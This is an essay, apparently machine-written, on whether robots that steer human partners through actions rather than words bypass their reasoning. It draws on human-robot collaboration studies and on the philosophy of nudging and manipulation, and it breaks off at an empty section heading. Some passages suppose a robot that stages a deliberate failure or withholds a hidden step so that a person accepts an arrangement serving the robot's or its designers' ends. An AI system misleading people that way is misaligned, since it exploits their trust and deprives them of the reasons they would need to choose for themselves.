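# Does steering a partner through actions rather than words bypass their reasoning?

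## The question and what it would mean to bypass reasoning

Steering a partner means choosing one's own behaviour partly for its expected effect on how the partner will act or learn. People often do this to each other without speaking. A driver edges forward to claim a gap, or a cook leaves the onions on the board so that someone else will chop them. Robots and software agents can now do it too. An agent that works repeatedly with the same person can change that person's habits by how it moves, what it demonstrates, or how it arranges the task before the person starts. The alternative to steering through actions is explicit advice, which means telling the partner what to do, with or without a reason.

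A common worry about steering a partner through actions rather than words is that it goes around the partner's reasoning instead of engaging it. Philosophers have debated the same worry about advertising and public policy, usually in terms of "bypassing" reason. But "bypassing" can mean several different things, and an influence can bypass reasoning in one sense but not in others.

### Carrying a table

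A person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either the door or the room on the way out. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor has a clear view of the doorway only in that position. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may well start turning the table the other way.

The case comes from *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017). Participants did the table-carrying task online, clicking buttons to turn the table and watching the result on video. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that robots increasingly have information their partners lack, so a robot that always follows the person's lead will sometimes make the team do worse.

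Suppose the robot has to get the person to switch to the better plan. It could turn the table its own way and hold. In the online task, the table didn't move when the two pulled in opposite directions, which is how people discovered the disagreement. The robot could also demonstrate the turn and go through the door while the person watches. It could start with the table half turned, so that the better way is also the shorter one. Nikolaidis and colleagues did the reverse. They needed participants to begin with the worse plan, so they started the table at a slight tilt that made the worse position look closer. Or the robot could say either "rotate clockwise" or "my sensor must face the door".

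| What the robot does | Words or action | Does it give the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the table its own way and holds | Action | No |
| Demonstrates the turn | Action | Not in words, but the person may see it |
| Starts the table half turned | Action | No |
| "Rotate clockwise" | Words | No |
| "My sensor must face the door" | Words | Yes |

Whether a robot uses words or actions to steer a person is a separate question from whether it gives them the reason. "Rotate clockwise" is a command, meaning advice in the imperative, and it gives the person no more information about the sensor than a silent shove does. A demonstration uses no words, but a person who sees the robot line up with the doorway and go through may work out why the robot should face that way.

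An experimenter can test the effect of using actions instead of words by comparing the silent turn with the command, since neither gives a reason. Comparing the command with the sentence about the sensor tests what the reason adds. If the experimenter compares the silent turn with the sentence about the sensor, both things change at once, and there is no way to tell which one caused a difference.

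Some sentences sound like explanations but don't give a reason. In one version of the table study, the robot said "I think I know the best way of doing the task". Nikolaidis and colleagues class this as telling the person why, but it contains no information about doors or sensors. At most it is evidence that a reason exists. It worked less well than the plain command. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a robot might do better by explaining that it can't see the door with its forward camera.

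### Influence that someone chose

Any robot that moves around people will change what they do, if only because they step out of its way. The question has become pressing because agents can now take into account how a partner will adapt when they plan. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) reserve "influence" for intentional changes to a person's behaviour that help the robot complete its task. They distinguish influence by design, such as through the robot's posture or appearance, from influence by action. They built their planner on the assumption that the robot's current actions will alter the person's later strategy as well as their immediate response.

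*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that repeatedly merges into the same driver's lane and continually estimates how ready the driver thinks the car is to give way. Drivers who conclude that it always gives way stop making room for it, so the system chooses manoeuvres partly for their effect on that belief. In one mode, it deliberately keeps the driver unsure. Thirty people drove against it in a simulator, in runs of twenty merges with each version.

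Other systems steer for gentler purposes. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that moves a shared task towards points where people with different goals would act differently, so that the person's next move reveals their goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that gets a similar result by doing the steps that would help with almost any goal and leaving its partner the steps that reveal which goal they have. The robot is still steering its partner here, but it does so to find out what the person wants and help with it, and the person probably loses nothing.

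A table that the last movers happened to leave half turned would affect a person's decision in the same way as one that the robot left half turned on purpose. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, still think it matters a good deal whether someone chose the influence. They argue that deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where an accident would have had just as strong an effect. Their claim is about the relation between two agents, and it leaves open what happens in the mind of the person who turns the table.

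### Reasons, reasoning and nudges

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a choice. The fact that the sensor must face the door is a reason to turn the table clockwise, even if nobody mentions it.

Reasoning is harder to define. It usually brings to mind someone working through considerations consciously and in words. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives the example of getting a friend to save more for retirement. You might sit down with her and do the maths on compound interest, or you might change the default on her form and rely on inertia. People tend to describe the maths as appealing to her reason and the default as bypassing it.

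But people also respond to evidence quickly and without words. Suppose the person carrying the table feels the far end swing towards the door and goes along with it because the other carrier can evidently see where they are heading. That person has responded to something that bears on the choice, and it would be odd to deny that this is reasoning just because they didn't put it into words. So reasoning includes quick, unspoken responses to evidence as well as deliberation. Under a narrower definition, nearly every wordless influence would bypass reasoning automatically, which would leave little to investigate. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, takes the broad view far enough to argue that well designed nudges give people reasons.

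A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts the choice without removing options or much altering incentives. Choice architecture is the setting in which someone makes a choice, including the defaults, the order and position of the options, and the starting state. Both terms come from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had cafeterias and pension forms in mind, but they also apply to machines. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* applies them to software that tries to keep its users engaged.

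Some later writers build more into the definition. Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys, for instance, define nudges as working by "tapping into a-rational psychological mechanisms". Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, objects that whether those mechanisms are rational is part of the dispute, so a definition shouldn't settle it. That seems right, and the plainer definition avoids the problem.

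By that definition, the half-turned table is a nudge. It makes one direction slightly easier, but the person can still turn the table either way. Turning the table and holding it is not a nudge, because the person can't turn it the other way while the robot holds on. Roboticists also use the word more loosely. Sagheb and colleagues, for example, describe a car "nudging into the human's lane", a physical move that a driver ignores at the risk of a crash.

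Non-argumentative influence, the widest of these terms, is any influence on a choice that works other than by stating reasons. A bare command counts, even though it consists of words. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, proposed the label for influences between rational persuasion and force, which bioethicists had been calling "manipulation". That word was too broad and too loaded, since it covered even a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture. She divides these influences into those that bypass reasoning, such as defaults and the set-up of the environment, and those that counter it, such as social pressure. Her scheme classes the half-turned table as bypassing by definition. It is safer to keep her label but leave the classification open, because whether arranging a task bypasses reasoning is the question at issue.

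### What "bypassing" could mean

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes several meanings philosophers have given the word. Critics dispute each as a definition of manipulation, but all are useful for describing what an influence does.

In the most literal sense, the no-input sense, an influence bypasses reasoning when the person's reasoning contributes nothing to the behaviour it produces. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a flash of text makes the viewer go and buy a drink. In the table example, suppose the robot and the person carry tables together every day for a month, and the robot adds a slight clockwise pull at the start of each lift. By the end, the person's arms start clockwise by themselves, and the person can't say when that began. This is called implicit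 learning, a change that comes through practice and that the learner neither intends nor can fully report.

In the hidden sense, an influence bypasses reasoning when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it, which is how Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation. Suppose the robot sets the table half turned before the person comes into the room. The person sees the angle, works out that clockwise is the shorter way round, and goes clockwise. That reasoning is sound, but the person doesn't know that the robot set the angle in order to produce it. The person can see the tilt but not its purpose, and philosophers disagree about which of the two has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad, for one, emphasizes the influencer's intentions.

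In the non-rational sense, influence bypasses reasoning when it works through something that is not a reason for the choice. For example, a robot might make a disappointed tone whenever a person pulls a table the wrong way. The person knows what the tone is for, thinks it over, feels bad, and gives in. The robot hid nothing and the person deliberated, but the show of disappointment has no bearing on which way the table should go. Words can do this as easily as tones can, since guilt trips and nagging are mostly verbal.

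A contrasting idea is that influence can exploit reasoning rather than bypass it, by using a person's working reasoning to lead them away from the reasons they have or to serve the influencer's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the most developed version of this idea to Massimo Renzo. Parmer raises a similar concern about nudges, whose designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' goals.

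Deliberate failure is a good test case. In the planning models that Nikolaidis and colleagues summarise, a robot may fail on purpose to teach its partner something. For example, it might let the person have their way and then bump the table they are carrying against the door frame. The person infers that the robot can't see the door from that side, and turns the table next time. If the inference is true, the robot has taught the person something by showing it. But the robot might be able to see well enough, and stage the bump because turning the table leaves the person with the heavy end. The person then reasons as well as before, but accepts an arrangement they had no reason to choose. A robot with sensors on both sides could get the same result by saying "my sensor must face the door", so even the approach in the last row of the table above doesn't guarantee that the person won't be misled.

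Blumenthal-Barby argues that the category an influence like steering falls into doesn't settle whether it is permissible, and that the answer depends on how it affects the person's autonomy and on the relationship between the two parties.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

Philosophical argument can make the charge that steering through actions bypasses reasoning precise enough to test. It can also show when two people who disagree about bypassing merely mean different things by the word, but it can't show how often bypassing happens.

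Formal models show what a steering agent aims at. The planner in the table study represents the person partly by a number called adaptability, the probability that they switch to the robot's way of doing the task after the two act differently. Someone who guesses that the robot must have a better view and someone who is merely tired of pushing can have the same adaptability, so the model shows that the robot aims to get the person to switch, but not how the person comes to do so.

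Counting how many participants turned the table clockwise can show that the influence worked, but not how. To test for bypassing in the hidden sense, an experimenter can ask people what they were aware of, or tell them about the influence and see whether it still works. *Nudgeability*, a review by de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), suggests that nudges do still work after disclosure. To test for the no-input sense, an experimenter can ask people to resist and see whether their arms still move clockwise.

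The non-rational sense needs a different test, one that moves the reason away from the door but keeps the pressure the same. The experimenter puts the sensor on the robot's back, lets the person find out, and has the robot make the same disappointed tone. A person who still gives in was probably not responding to anything about the door.

Exploitation is the hardest to detect by studying the person, because their reasoning is working normally. Detecting it requires knowing what the designers set the robot to maximise and whether what it showed or said was true.

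## The argument over nudges: do they work around reasoning or give reasons?

Most of the philosophical debate about bypassing reasoning concerns nudges, and the arguments don't depend on whether a person or a robot arranged the choice.

In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Nudges and Reasoning*, Levy quotes a short version of the charge against nudges from the writer Tamsin Shaw. She complains that the behavioural techniques of governments and companies "do not appeal to our reason" and work on unconscious biases and emotional triggers instead. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

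1. To respect people as thinkers, you have to influence them by giving them reasons.
2. Nudges influence people by triggering automatic dispositions, such as the tendency to leave a form the way they found it.
3. Automatic dispositions don't respond to reasons.
4. So nudges bypass people's reasoning.
5. So nudging people fails to respect them as thinkers.

Critics tend to assume that automatic dispositions don't respond to reasons. The idea comes from dual process theory, made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which distinguishes type one processes, which are fast, effortless and mostly unconscious, from type two processes, which are slow, effortful and conscious. Levy explains in The Philosophers' Magazine why many people think only the slow ones count as reasoning. The fast ones are rigid, so someone who sees a long thin thing on the path jumps before checking whether it's a snake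 or a stick. They may also suit a world that has largely gone, since taking what is available now made more sense in the Palaeolithic than it does for someone choosing a pension.

Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, states the charge more carefully. He sets aside nudges that inform people, such as calorie labels, because they give people something to reason with. He calls the rest brute nudges. Someone using a brute nudge deliberately makes a choice more likely by triggering processes that are neither reflective nor fully deliberate, while leaving the other options open. Grundmann thinks that most brute nudges bypass reasoning, but he doesn't conclude that they leave people worse informed. He imagines members of a political party who refuse to believe, against overwhelming evidence, that their charismatic leader committed a murder. The court's public relations manager gets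 them to believe it by choosing photographs in which the leader looks ugly and suspicious. Grundmann argues that, on some theories of knowledge, the party members now know that he did it, because someone who knows the truth is reliably steering them towards it. Even a reader who accepts this may dislike the photographs, since an influence can lead people to the right answer and still bypass their reasoning.

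Hausman and Welch's 2010 criticism of nudging relies less on psychology than Shaw's does. Collins quotes them conceding that an attempt at rational persuasion may succeed because of "the softness of our smile" and not because the argument is sound. Even if all persuasion worked partly like that, they say, persuading people would still differ hugely in aim and attitude from shaping their choices. They also want government policy to be overt, according to socialscience.international's *Daniel Hausman*. An objection to aims and attitudes holds whatever psychologists discover about defaults, but it doesn't establish whether the person being nudged was reasoning. Hausman (2022) returns to the psychology in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, where he writes that nudges are meant to correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the same mechanisms that create them.

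### What each sense of bypassing catches

Critics who say that nudges bypass reasoning often want to show that nudges are manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle considers whether manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses reasoning, and finds problems with every version of that definition.

He starts with a man called Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. Irving has tried to persuade her with reasons and failed. He might now charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his plan or threaten to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but none of them bypasses Tonya's reasoning in the no-input sense, because she still has to decide whether to give in. That sense fits the popular idea of hypnosis and conditioning, but almost nothing that people do to each other in ordinary life.

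It doesn't fit many nudges either. By definition, a nudge lets people easily choose otherwise, so they can at least use their reasoning to reject the option it favors. The closest case is probably an employee who never opens the pension form and so saves at the default rate. Her reasoning contributed nothing to the result, though it's also a stretch to say the default made her do something.

The hidden sense of manipulation does better with framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. They hear every word but may not notice that the wording is influencing them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition covers this case and explains why people would object, since they can't critically examine an influence they haven't noticed. But it leaves out nagging, peer pressure and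 guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Belohrad's emphasis on hidden intentions doesn't help with a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents know exactly what the teenager intends. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but the teenager can't do that either, and the nagging may well work anyway.

Whether a nudge is hidden depends on the circumstances. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level uses the same nudge whether or not it hangs up a sign explaining why. So a critic who relies on the hidden sense is objecting to secrecy about nudges, and a sign that people read would largely answer the objection.

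The remaining sense, the non-rational one, has the opposite problem and covers too much. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects may tell a smoker nothing new. A parent who asks a child to imagine being shoved is appealing more to feeling than to fact. People dress up for job interviews, although one good suit is very weak evidence of what someone is like to work with. Few people would call any of this manipulation. A natural repair is to count fitting emotions as rational, so that fear becomes a proper response to the prospect of lung cancer. That seems sensible, but then someone has to say which emotions fit which choices, which is roughly the question critics had hoped the idea of bypassing would settle.

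These are objections to a definition of manipulation, and nudges could still bypass reasoning in one sense or another. But a critic can't conclude that a nudge is manipulative just because it works without an argument and so can be said to "bypass" reasoning. Nudges hardly ever bypass reasoning in the sense that is plainly sinister. They might often bypass it in another sense, but that sense also covers wearing a tie to a job interview.

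### Something has to be at eye level

Thaler and Sunstein reply that some influence of this kind is unavoidable, so it may as well do people good. This reply doesn't dispute that nudges bypass reasoning. A canteen has to put something at eye level, and if nobody thinks about it, the retailer will fill the spot with whatever has the highest profit margin. Similarly, a doctor who reports both the survival rate and the death rate has to say one of them first.

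The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where he can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes to make him late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Grundmann makes the related point that even if people can't avoid irrelevant influences on their decisions, others can avoid nudging them on purpose.

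The subway story does show that an influence can be unavoidable in general and still be wrong when someone uses it deliberately. But Jones also ruins his rival's chances, and much of the outrage comes from that. If Jones, who is bound to lean on somebody, leaned so as to stop a stranger falling out of the door, hardly anyone would complain. So neither the inevitability argument nor the subway story settles whether nudging is acceptable. In both cases, the answer still depends on what the nudger is trying to do, which is close to Hausman and Welch's view. The inevitability argument does at least show that shoppers don't reason undisturbed until a nudger comes along.

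Everyone in this exchange assumes that putting fruit at eye level bypasses reasoning. Levy writes in The Philosophers' Magazine that he used to find the inevitability reply convincing, but now thinks the defenders and the critics share a mistake.

### Defaults as advice

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy argues that a mental process, however fast or unconscious, counts as a reasoning mechanism if its function is to respond to reasons about as strongly as they deserve. He also argues that other people's recommendations are often good reasons. For example, someone who knows little about pensions does well to listen to someone who knows more.

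The argument depends on treating a default as an unspoken recommendation. An option usually becomes the default because most people find it good enough or because experts chose it. Listing an option first or placing it at eye level can also be a way of recommending it. Levy thinks people tend to follow these cues because evolution or culture has equipped them to respond to such information. If that's right, a person who accepts a well-chosen default is taking advice, quickly and without noticing, and this bypasses her reasoning no more than taking a tip from a colleague would.

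Levy applies this to an experiment with lung specialists. Researchers described a patient and asked whether the doctors would order a CT scan, and 54% said yes. When other specialists were told that someone had already ordered the scan but it hadn't happened yet, 71% kept the order. The researchers considered this a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is also evidence about the patient, and that a sensible specialist gives it some weight. Similarly, he argues that when tired or distracted people rely more on shortcuts, they are temporarily less expert and so have more reason to trust what looks like advice.

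Elections are a harder case for Levy. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a small advantage, even though the order of names comes from a lottery and so carries no information about who would govern well. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, one estimate is that 0.7% of all votes come from "donkey voters", who number the candidates from top to bottom. Levy answers that the mechanism is still a reasoning mechanism and has merely misfired, as all kinds of reasoning sometimes do. People who reflect carefully will still accept an invalid argument if they like its conclusion, and expert handball players choose worse when they have time to think than when they must respond at once. He also points out that ballot order mostly affects voters who know little about the candidates, as one would expect if people treated it as weak advice.

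On Levy's view, then, when a supermarket puts sweets by the till, the nudge is bad because it gives shoppers a bad reason, as a liar does, and not because it bypasses their reasoning.

Andreas Schmidt, another defender of nudges, reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that nudges give anyone reasons. On his "ecological" account, a way of deciding is rational in a type of environment to the extent that it lets someone with a particular psychology reliably achieve her ends there. "Take the first thing that looks good enough" is then a good rule for a health-conscious person in a canteen where fruit comes first, but a worse one where cake does. Moving the fruit to the front makes her more rational, because her habit then suits her surroundings better. Oddly, this means a person can become more rational overnight because somebody rearranged the canteen. But the account does explain how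 a quick, unreflective habit can be a good one, without requiring the person to detect anyone's advice.

### Doubts about whether nudges give reasons

Grundmann thinks that Levy over-intellectualizes why people stick with a default. Changing it takes effort, and often people don't bother. In that case it doesn't matter whether the default was good evidence, because they didn't act on that evidence. The figures from the lung specialists can't settle this. The 71 per cent could reflect doctors deferring to a colleague or finding it a nuisance to cancel a scan. Psychologists have found some evidence that people read defaults as recommendations, but a person can do that and still keep the default out of laziness. A better test would be to tell people that someone had picked the default at random. If they stuck to it just as firmly, it couldn't be because they took it as advice.

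Grundmann adds some nudges that he thinks don't involve reasons. One is telling people what most of their peers do. This seems his weakest example, since what other people do is often decent evidence, as when someone picks the busier of two restaurants. Another is describing a choice in terms of losses, which exploits people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. He has a better case here, because the amount at stake is the same under either description. He also mentions voters who know little about the candidates and choose the one they like best, which replaces a hard question with an easy one. So Levy may well be right about some of the things called nudges and wrong about others.

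Levy's account may also have trouble with failures. A cigarette advertisement draws attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to smoke. Levy would presumably say that the mechanism is misfiring. Parmer, who has some sympathy with Levy, objects that we can't tell a misfire from normal working until we know more about what the mechanism is. Calling it fast and automatic describes only its outward features. Without an independent account of its function, Levy can attribute every success to reasoning and dismiss any failure as a misfire.

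Parmer suggests looking at the particular rule a person is using. One such rule is to do nothing if you don't have enough information to make an informed choice. In his analysis, a default on a form is a nudge because it makes that rule usable. A person is nudged if she concludes that she lacks the information and this triggers the rule, but she performs a nudged action only if she then follows it. She might instead decide to find out more, because this is her pension. She can reason at each of these points, and she is reasoning well if the rule is a good one and she's willing to drop it when she sees a better way to decide. So a nudge can work entirely through an automatic disposition without bypassing reasoning in the no-input sense.

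The philosopher Thomas Douglas grants much of what Schmidt and Levy say and shows what follows from it. He imagines a prison canteen so cool that the prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that makes people thirsty, the same one the body makes when it's short of water. The staff tell the prisoners what they're doing and why, but there is nowhere else to eat. Some prisoners take a cup of water that they otherwise wouldn't have taken.

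Most people will feel that the staff are not treating the prisoners as rational agents, but the spray seems acceptable on Schmidt's account. Responding to thirst is a habit that generally serves people's ends, and in a cold room the spray makes it serve them better. Moving the fruit improves a habit in much the same way.

Douglas asks whether Levy's account also permits the thirst-hormone spray, starting with what it would take for a nudge to give advice. People must recognize the advice, not just respond as though someone had advised them. Suppose a person assumes that every café receipt she finds on the pavement was dropped to recommend the café. Even when one really was, she hasn't recognized a recommendation, because she would have thought the same about any receipt. Shoppers who pick whatever is at eye level may be in the same position, and Douglas cites a food-placement experiment in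 which explaining the motive didn't change the effect. Levy could make the weaker claim that nudges convey reasons as long as people's responses depend on whether they really have those reasons. But suppose the hormone works better on the most dehydrated prisoners. Their responses would then depend on their reasons too, so the spray would pass the test.

A defender of nudges could reply that a prisoner can look at the fruit, think about it and decide it isn't worth having, whereas the spray alters his body without going through his senses. But Douglas can let the prisoner stop and think about his thirst before he drinks. The example suggests that satisfying Levy's and Schmidt's conditions isn't enough to show that someone has treated you as a rational agent, though it doesn't prove that nudges bypass reasoning.

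### Reasoning well and still being misled

In *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, Keeling (2017) criticises Levy's defence of "nudges to reason" in an earlier paper, *Nudges in a post-truth world*. These nudges make people more receptive to real evidence, for example by delivering a correction through a source on their own political side. Levy argues that such nudges respect people's autonomy because they appeal to their capacity to deliberate.

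Keeling is willing to suppose that nudges appeal to reasoning, but he denies that this makes them respectful. Suppose you have to choose between A and B, and only two pieces of evidence bear on the choice. Knowing either one alone would give you overriding reason to choose A, but knowing both would give you decisive reason to choose B. I tell you one and withhold the other. You reason perfectly and choose A. I have deceived you, and the deception depended on your reasoning well.

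This objection applies equally to the paper in which Levy says that nudges give reasons. He could accept most of it, since he already says that nudges can undermine autonomy by supplying bad reasons. But the evidence in Keeling's example is true and relevant, and the problem is what it leaves out. This problem matters more than outright lying when someone steers through action, because a default or a tilted table nearly always presents one consideration and omits the rest.

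Keeling also argues, less convincingly, that nudges to reason are disrespectful. He imagines a law that makes a partisan newspaper publish some arguments from the other side. He thinks this insults the readers, who deserve to be treated as if they had weighed their sources and chosen this one for good reasons. By that standard, it would be hard to offer anyone an argument they hadn't looked for without insulting them.

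Parmer worries about designers who exploit people's self-guidance, and this worry comes from his view that the people being nudged are reasoning well. He describes a technology company whose "Wellness Guru" lays out the staff canteen with well-lit fruit at the entrance and biscuits low down at the far end. The employees take the first thing that's good enough, which is a reasonable way to choose lunch. The designer can count on this even if the company only wants more work out of them in the afternoon. If nudges disabled people's judgement, designers couldn't use it in this way, so a successful defence against the charge that nudges bypass reasoning makes Parmer's worry more serious.

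### The half-turned table

In the table-carrying example, the robot leaves the table half turned so that clockwise is also the shorter way round. The shorter way is less work, which gives the person a reason to prefer it, although the original charge would be that the robot gave no reason and bypassed their reasoning by relying on their automatic preference for less effort. The tilt differs from a default in this respect. Douglas makes the same point about food: if items at eye level are easier to reach, the staff have created a small reason to take them. So a person who turns the table clockwise to save effort is responding to a reason, though not to the robot's own reason, which was the sensor.

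For Levy, the angle could work as advice about the turn. This is far-fetched in a first encounter, because tables stand at all sorts of angles, and someone who took every angle for a hint would be like the woman with the receipts. It is more plausible once the two have moved thirty tables together and the starting angle has nearly always led to an easy exit. The person may then have learned, perhaps without putting it into words, that the angle means something. Grundmann would still suspect that the person is only saving effort. One could test this by having the person watch removal men dump the table at the same angle. If the person turns it clockwise just as readily, they weren't taking the robot's advice.

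Schmidt wouldn't need people to treat the robot's tilt as advice. "Turn it the shorter way" is a good rule for moving furniture, and it's a better one when the robot sets the angle, because the shorter way then also gets the table through the door. Douglas could ask about a wristband that makes a person's arms feel heavy whenever they start to turn the table anticlockwise. Avoiding effort is as useful a habit with the wristband as with the tilt, since both get the table through the door. Anyone who thinks the wristband is worse than the tilt needs an explanation that Schmidt's account doesn't give.

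Suppose turning clockwise means the person has to walk backwards down a step that only the robot knows about. The tilt accurately shows which way is shorter, and the person draws the right conclusion from it, but they might have chosen differently if they had known about the step. This is a version of Keeling's case involving a table. If the robot's designers chose clockwise because it saves the robot's battery, it is also Parmer's case, and the person's reasoning is still sound.

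The inevitability argument holds in part, because the robot has to put the table down at some angle, and even a random angle would make one way shorter than the other. But Thaler and Sunstein's reply compares choosing an arrangement only with leaving it to chance or to somebody worse. A robot that can speak can also leave the table half turned and mention the sensor and the step.

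## What showing, arranging and telling each offer a person who reasons

The debate about nudges mostly concerns what happens in people's minds when someone nudges them. But people can only reason with the material they have, so it also helps to ask what the influencer has given them. The robot carrying the table can show its partner something, arrange something, or tell them something, and each gives the partner different material.

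### Photographs and drawings

The philosopher Paul Grice wanted to know how telling someone something differs from merely getting them to believe it. In *Meaning* (1957), he imagines two ways of letting Mr X know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. He could show Mr X a photograph of the pair or draw him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious whatever Grice intended by it, even if somebody had left it in his room by accident. The drawing works only if Mr X thinks Grice is trying to inform him of something, because otherwise it might be a doodle.

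Grice concludes that the drawing means something in a way that the photograph doesn't. Roughly, a person means something by an act if he intends it to affect an audience, and intends this to happen because the audience recognizes that intention. It isn't enough for the intention to be open. A child who feels faint might let her mother see how pale she is, and a man might leave the china his daughter broke lying around for his wife to find. Neither has told anyone anything, because the pale face and the broken china are convincing by themselves. Grice calls this "deliberately and openly letting someone know".

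This distinction isn't the same as the one between words and actions. The drawing has no words. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at it, and only the wave means anything in Grice's sense. To get a greedy man out of the room, Grice could throw a pound note out of the window or give the man a little push. The push could count as telling him to go, while the banknote gives him a motive to leave.

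The robot's silent options divide in the same way. Turning the table and holding it there is like the policeman standing in the road. A short tug followed by a pause is more like the little push, since it only works if the person takes it as a request. The half-turned table resembles the pound note, because it makes one option more attractive. A demonstration is closer to the photograph, because anyone who sees the table go through the doorway learns that it fits, even if the robot wasn't trying to show them.

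Grice also imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognizes a special grunt as a signal that Grice wants him to blush. Grice denies that the grunt means anything, because recognizing the intention has to be "a reason and not merely a cause" for the audience. So an influence that bypasses someone's reasoning in the no-input sense can't be a way of telling them something. But many influences that tell people nothing still engage their reasoning, as the photograph does when Mr X sees it.

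Grice's account also adds a condition to Levy's idea that defaults are unspoken recommendations. Setting a default would count as telling someone to choose an option only if she chose it partly because she thought somebody was recommending it.

### What a speaker takes on

Suppose the robot says "my sensor must face the door" to someone who can't see the sensor. They might believe it because the robot's statements have usually been true, much as they might trust a thermometer. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that this explanation is incomplete because telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. In his view, the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this makes her statement a reason to believe it.

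Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If I tell you something and you trust me, I take on part of the responsibility for what you conclude, whereas if I only change the evidence in front of you, that responsibility stays with you. This is a version of what philosophers call the assurance view.

A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews begins with Sang-Hee telling the reviewer that a shop closes early. He believes her and changes his plans. If the shop turns out to be open all evening, he can complain to her. He would have much less of a complaint if he had seen her hurrying along with a shopping bag and concluded for himself that it was closing early.

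The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses an example of Kant's to show how this applies to deception. I have no plans to travel, but I want you to think I'm leaving. I could pack a suitcase in front of you, lie by saying "I am leaving town", or hint at it by saying "Don't worry if you do not find me here tomorrow". You could end up with the same false belief in each case. But when I speak, I invite you to understand and believe me, whereas when I pack, I only let you watch. That invitation makes me responsible for what I assert, though arguably less so for what I only hint at.

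A silent move can lack both a claim that the other person can question and a speaker who has to answer for that claim if it proves false. Someone who is told about the sensor can ask where it is, or whether the robot could turn around instead. If they only feel the table swing clockwise, they might conclude that the robot has a better view, that its end is heavy, or that a motor has stuck, but they have no particular statement to dispute.

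The assurance view probably can't fully explain why people should believe what they hear. An assurance from a habitual liar is worth very little, so a speaker's record must matter too. It is also unclear whether a robot can take responsibility for anything. Grice had a related difficulty with traffic lights. A red light means that traffic must stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody at the council meant this by a particular change of the light. Grice still thought the meaning had something to do with somebody's intentions.

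A talking robot may be in the same position, with its makers or operators answerable for what it says. If nobody is answerable, its statements are more like the reading on a fuel gauge. The person can still question and check them, which is an advantage over a shove, but has nobody to hold to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same gap in accountability for software that learns by trial and error to influence its users. Some philosophers say such software manipulates people only in a looser sense, while others would call it manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this.

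### What a move can offer that words can't

Evidence can persuade someone who doesn't trust the person presenting it. Mr X may think Grice is a troublemaker and still believe the photograph. A person who has stopped believing anything the robot says can still watch the table clear the door frame. They can also notice things nobody set out to show them, such as how close the corner came to the wall, whereas a sentence about the sensor contains only what its author chose to include.

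Somebody still chooses what to demonstrate, and the choice can mislead. For example, the robot might perform the clockwise turn on a day when the door is propped wide open. Even an honest demonstration shows only that one way works, and the watcher has to work out why, or whether the other way would have failed. They may also just copy it, and it would take experiments to find out how often people do that.

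Context can supply some of what silent evidence lacks. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, considers someone who shows a friend pictures of suffering farm animals to get the friend to become a vegetarian. Galley counts this as offering reasons, provided both understand that the pictures are meant to change the friend's mind. A demonstration could meet the same condition if the robot stopped, waited until the person was watching, and made the turn slowly. The person would know that the robot was showing them something, and could look for what was wrong with it.

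A wordless correction can also be more tactful. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, says that being told "you don't know what you're talking about" would sting him more in a conversation about Kant than in one about baking, because people regard his views on Kant as a sign of his competence. He is writing about political arguments, but a removal man with thirty years' experience might feel the same if a robot explained to him, in front of his colleagues, how to get a table through a doorway. A tug on the table spares him that by leaving unsaid that he was wrong, but it also gives him nothing to argue against.

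### Arranging the situation

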